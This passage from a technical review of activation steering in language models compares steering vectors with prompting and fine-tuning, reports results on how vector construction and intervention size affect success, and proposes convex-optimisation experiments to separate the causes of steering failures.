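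Later work has narrowed or closed this gap. Heyman and Vandeputte's token-by-token method compares favourably with prompting on the benchmark. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) takes its vectors from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a large dictionary of directions from hidden states, and finds that they can outperform simple baselines. However, it picks the best of 20 strengths for each direction, and prompting has no such setting.

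*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) has the most informative comparison for the geometry. On 500 concepts in Gemma 2 2B, a shift adapter, which learns vectors to add to the hidden states, scored 0.867, compared with 0.914 for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that makes small changes to the weights. So adding constant vectors works nearly as well as LoRA here if the vectors are trained well. The large deficit of the early steering methods must have come mostly from their choice of vectors, and neither the readout nor the additive form made it unavoidable.

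### Better vectors for the same intervention

If poor vectors cause most failures, better vectors should fix most of them. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where Steering Signals Come From* by changing only the hidden states they used to build the vectors. They steered three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters towards 20 targets, including mentioning cats or coffee, writing in an angry or emoji-heavy style, refusing, and giving nonsensical answers.

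Steering vectors made by averaging the model's states over finished answers that show the behaviour, a common method, succeeded 19.8% of the time. Vectors made from the state at the end of a prompt that asks for the behaviour, just before the model answers, succeeded 47.6% of the time. Ye and colleagues conclude from this that a good vector captures what the model is about to do rather than what the text already shows.

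They then refined the second recipe with prompts that contain an instruction, three worked examples and an unfinished answer. They subtracted the state for the same ending without the instruction and examples, to remove the effect of the last question and the unfinished answer on the vector. The table shows success rates for vectors built by averaging.

| Model | No subtraction | Subtracting contrasting prompts | Subtracting the same ending |
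|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 28.8% | 60.1% | 86.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8% | 34.8% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.6% | 58.4% | 72.5% |

These figures use the best layers and strengths for each condition, so they can't be compared with Fan and colleagues' averages, and they probably overstate what a user with preset settings would get. But when Ye and colleagues chose the settings on some questions and tested them on others, states from just before the answer still gave better vectors than finished answers.

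This is the best evidence that poor vectors cause many failures. Success on Gemma tripled even though the model, its readout and the way of adding the vector stayed the same. The result also weakens the claim that concepts lack a single direction, at least for targets like these. Fan and colleagues built their vectors from texts that display the concept, which resembles the weaker recipe, so some of their failures may have the same cause. About 45% of the attempts on Llama still failed, and it is unclear whether better vectors would fix those.

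### A new answer from the old computation

Steering can also succeed at one token while the model keeps working from its original information. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, began by showing a case where that information does change. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. Then they changed the model's internal record of one written state, without changing the text, and checked the next step.

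In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for control edits. Changing the next move changed the result accordingly. The edit had therefore altered the state the model used in its computation, rather than simply favouring a particular answer.

The results were different for function vectors. Shih and colleagues used one to make a Qwen model put verbs in the past tense and another to make a Llama model translate English into Spanish. They started from prompts with scrambled examples and compared several changes to the hidden state at the last position. The table gives each change's effect as a share of the gain from replacing the hidden states at the chosen layer and all later layers with those from a correct prompt.

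| Change at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the state from the correct prompt | 1% | −2% |
| Add the function vector at full size | 54% | 82% |
| Add it at the size of the natural change | 1% | 2% |

The full-size vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the natural change, which is the difference between the states for the scrambled and correct prompts. In Qwen, three other structured directions of the same length worked slightly better than the function vector, while in Llama only the function vector had much effect. When Shih and colleagues gave the answers new labels, part of the steering effect stayed with the old label, which suggests a push towards particular words.

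None of this counts as failure for a single token, because the readout depends only on the final state. But it could explain why steered text goes wrong later. A model that writes a Spanish word because of a large push may not have switched to translating, so its next steps can follow the original task. The evidence covers only one task and one layer per model, both chosen because steering worked well there. Copying the state at a single position might also fail because the model stores the task in several places.

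### Experiments that would separate the causes

Most of these studies compare one steering method with another, which can't show how much of a failure comes from the readout. Optimising the final state directly can. Suppose we want the distribution q over the next token. The cross-entropy at the final state x is

L(x) = log Z(x) − (Σ q_i w_i)·x − Σ q_i b_i

where Z is again the sum of the exponentials of the logits. The first term is convex in x and the others are linear or constant, so L is convex and a search can't get stuck at a false minimum. The lowest possible value for any distribution is the entropy of q, which the search reaches or approaches only if final states can match q as closely as we like. Any remaining gap is a limit of the readout.

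Suppose we want the toy readout with "father", "mother", "friend" and "boss" to give "father" and "mother" 50% each. The search ends at the origin, where all four words have 25%. L is log 4 there and the target's entropy is log 2, so no intervention before the readout can close the remaining gap of 0.69.

The same calculation can separate other causes if we add one restriction at a time:

| What the search may choose | What a much higher loss than in the row above means |
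|---|---|
| Any distribution | (starting point) |
| A separate final state for each prompt | The readout can't produce the target |
| One vector, added to every prompt's final state | Different prompts need different pushes |
| Only the strength of the usual steering vector | The recipe gives a poor vector |

Finding the best shared vector is also a convex problem if we add the vector after the final normalisation. To keep the comparison fair, steering should not move any state outside the ellipsoid that normalised states lie on. The region inside it is convex, so the search stays reliable. But real states lie only on the surface, so if the best state is inside, the true limit may be somewhat tighter.

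If the target q comes from the same model's output under a helpful prompt, it automatically passes the test in the second row, because a final state has already produced it. Such a target can be used to separate the last two causes, but it can't be used to find a limit of the readout. That requires a target from another source, such as "king" at 50% and "woman" at 40% in the sentence about the jester.

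No one seems to have published the whole comparison. It would also need to cover the middle layers, where most people steer. There, a vector trained directly on the target output would serve as the third row. If training finds a good vector, the usual recipe was at fault. But the problem is no longer convex in these layers, so training may miss a good vector even if one exists.

Three further experiments would test the explanations that this comparison leaves out. The first would test timing by keeping the vector fixed, varying only its strength between positions, and checking whether formatting concepts improve most. The second would test whether some concepts lack a single direction. It would train two or three vectors, let a classifier choose one for each new prompt, and compare the results with those from one trained vector. If the small set succeeds where the best single vector fails,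 the concept needs several directions. The third would test whether steering leaves the model's computation unchanged by following the steered token with a step that depends on it, as Shih and colleagues did with the next move. That step will use the new value if steering changed the model's state, and the old value if steering only made a word more likely.
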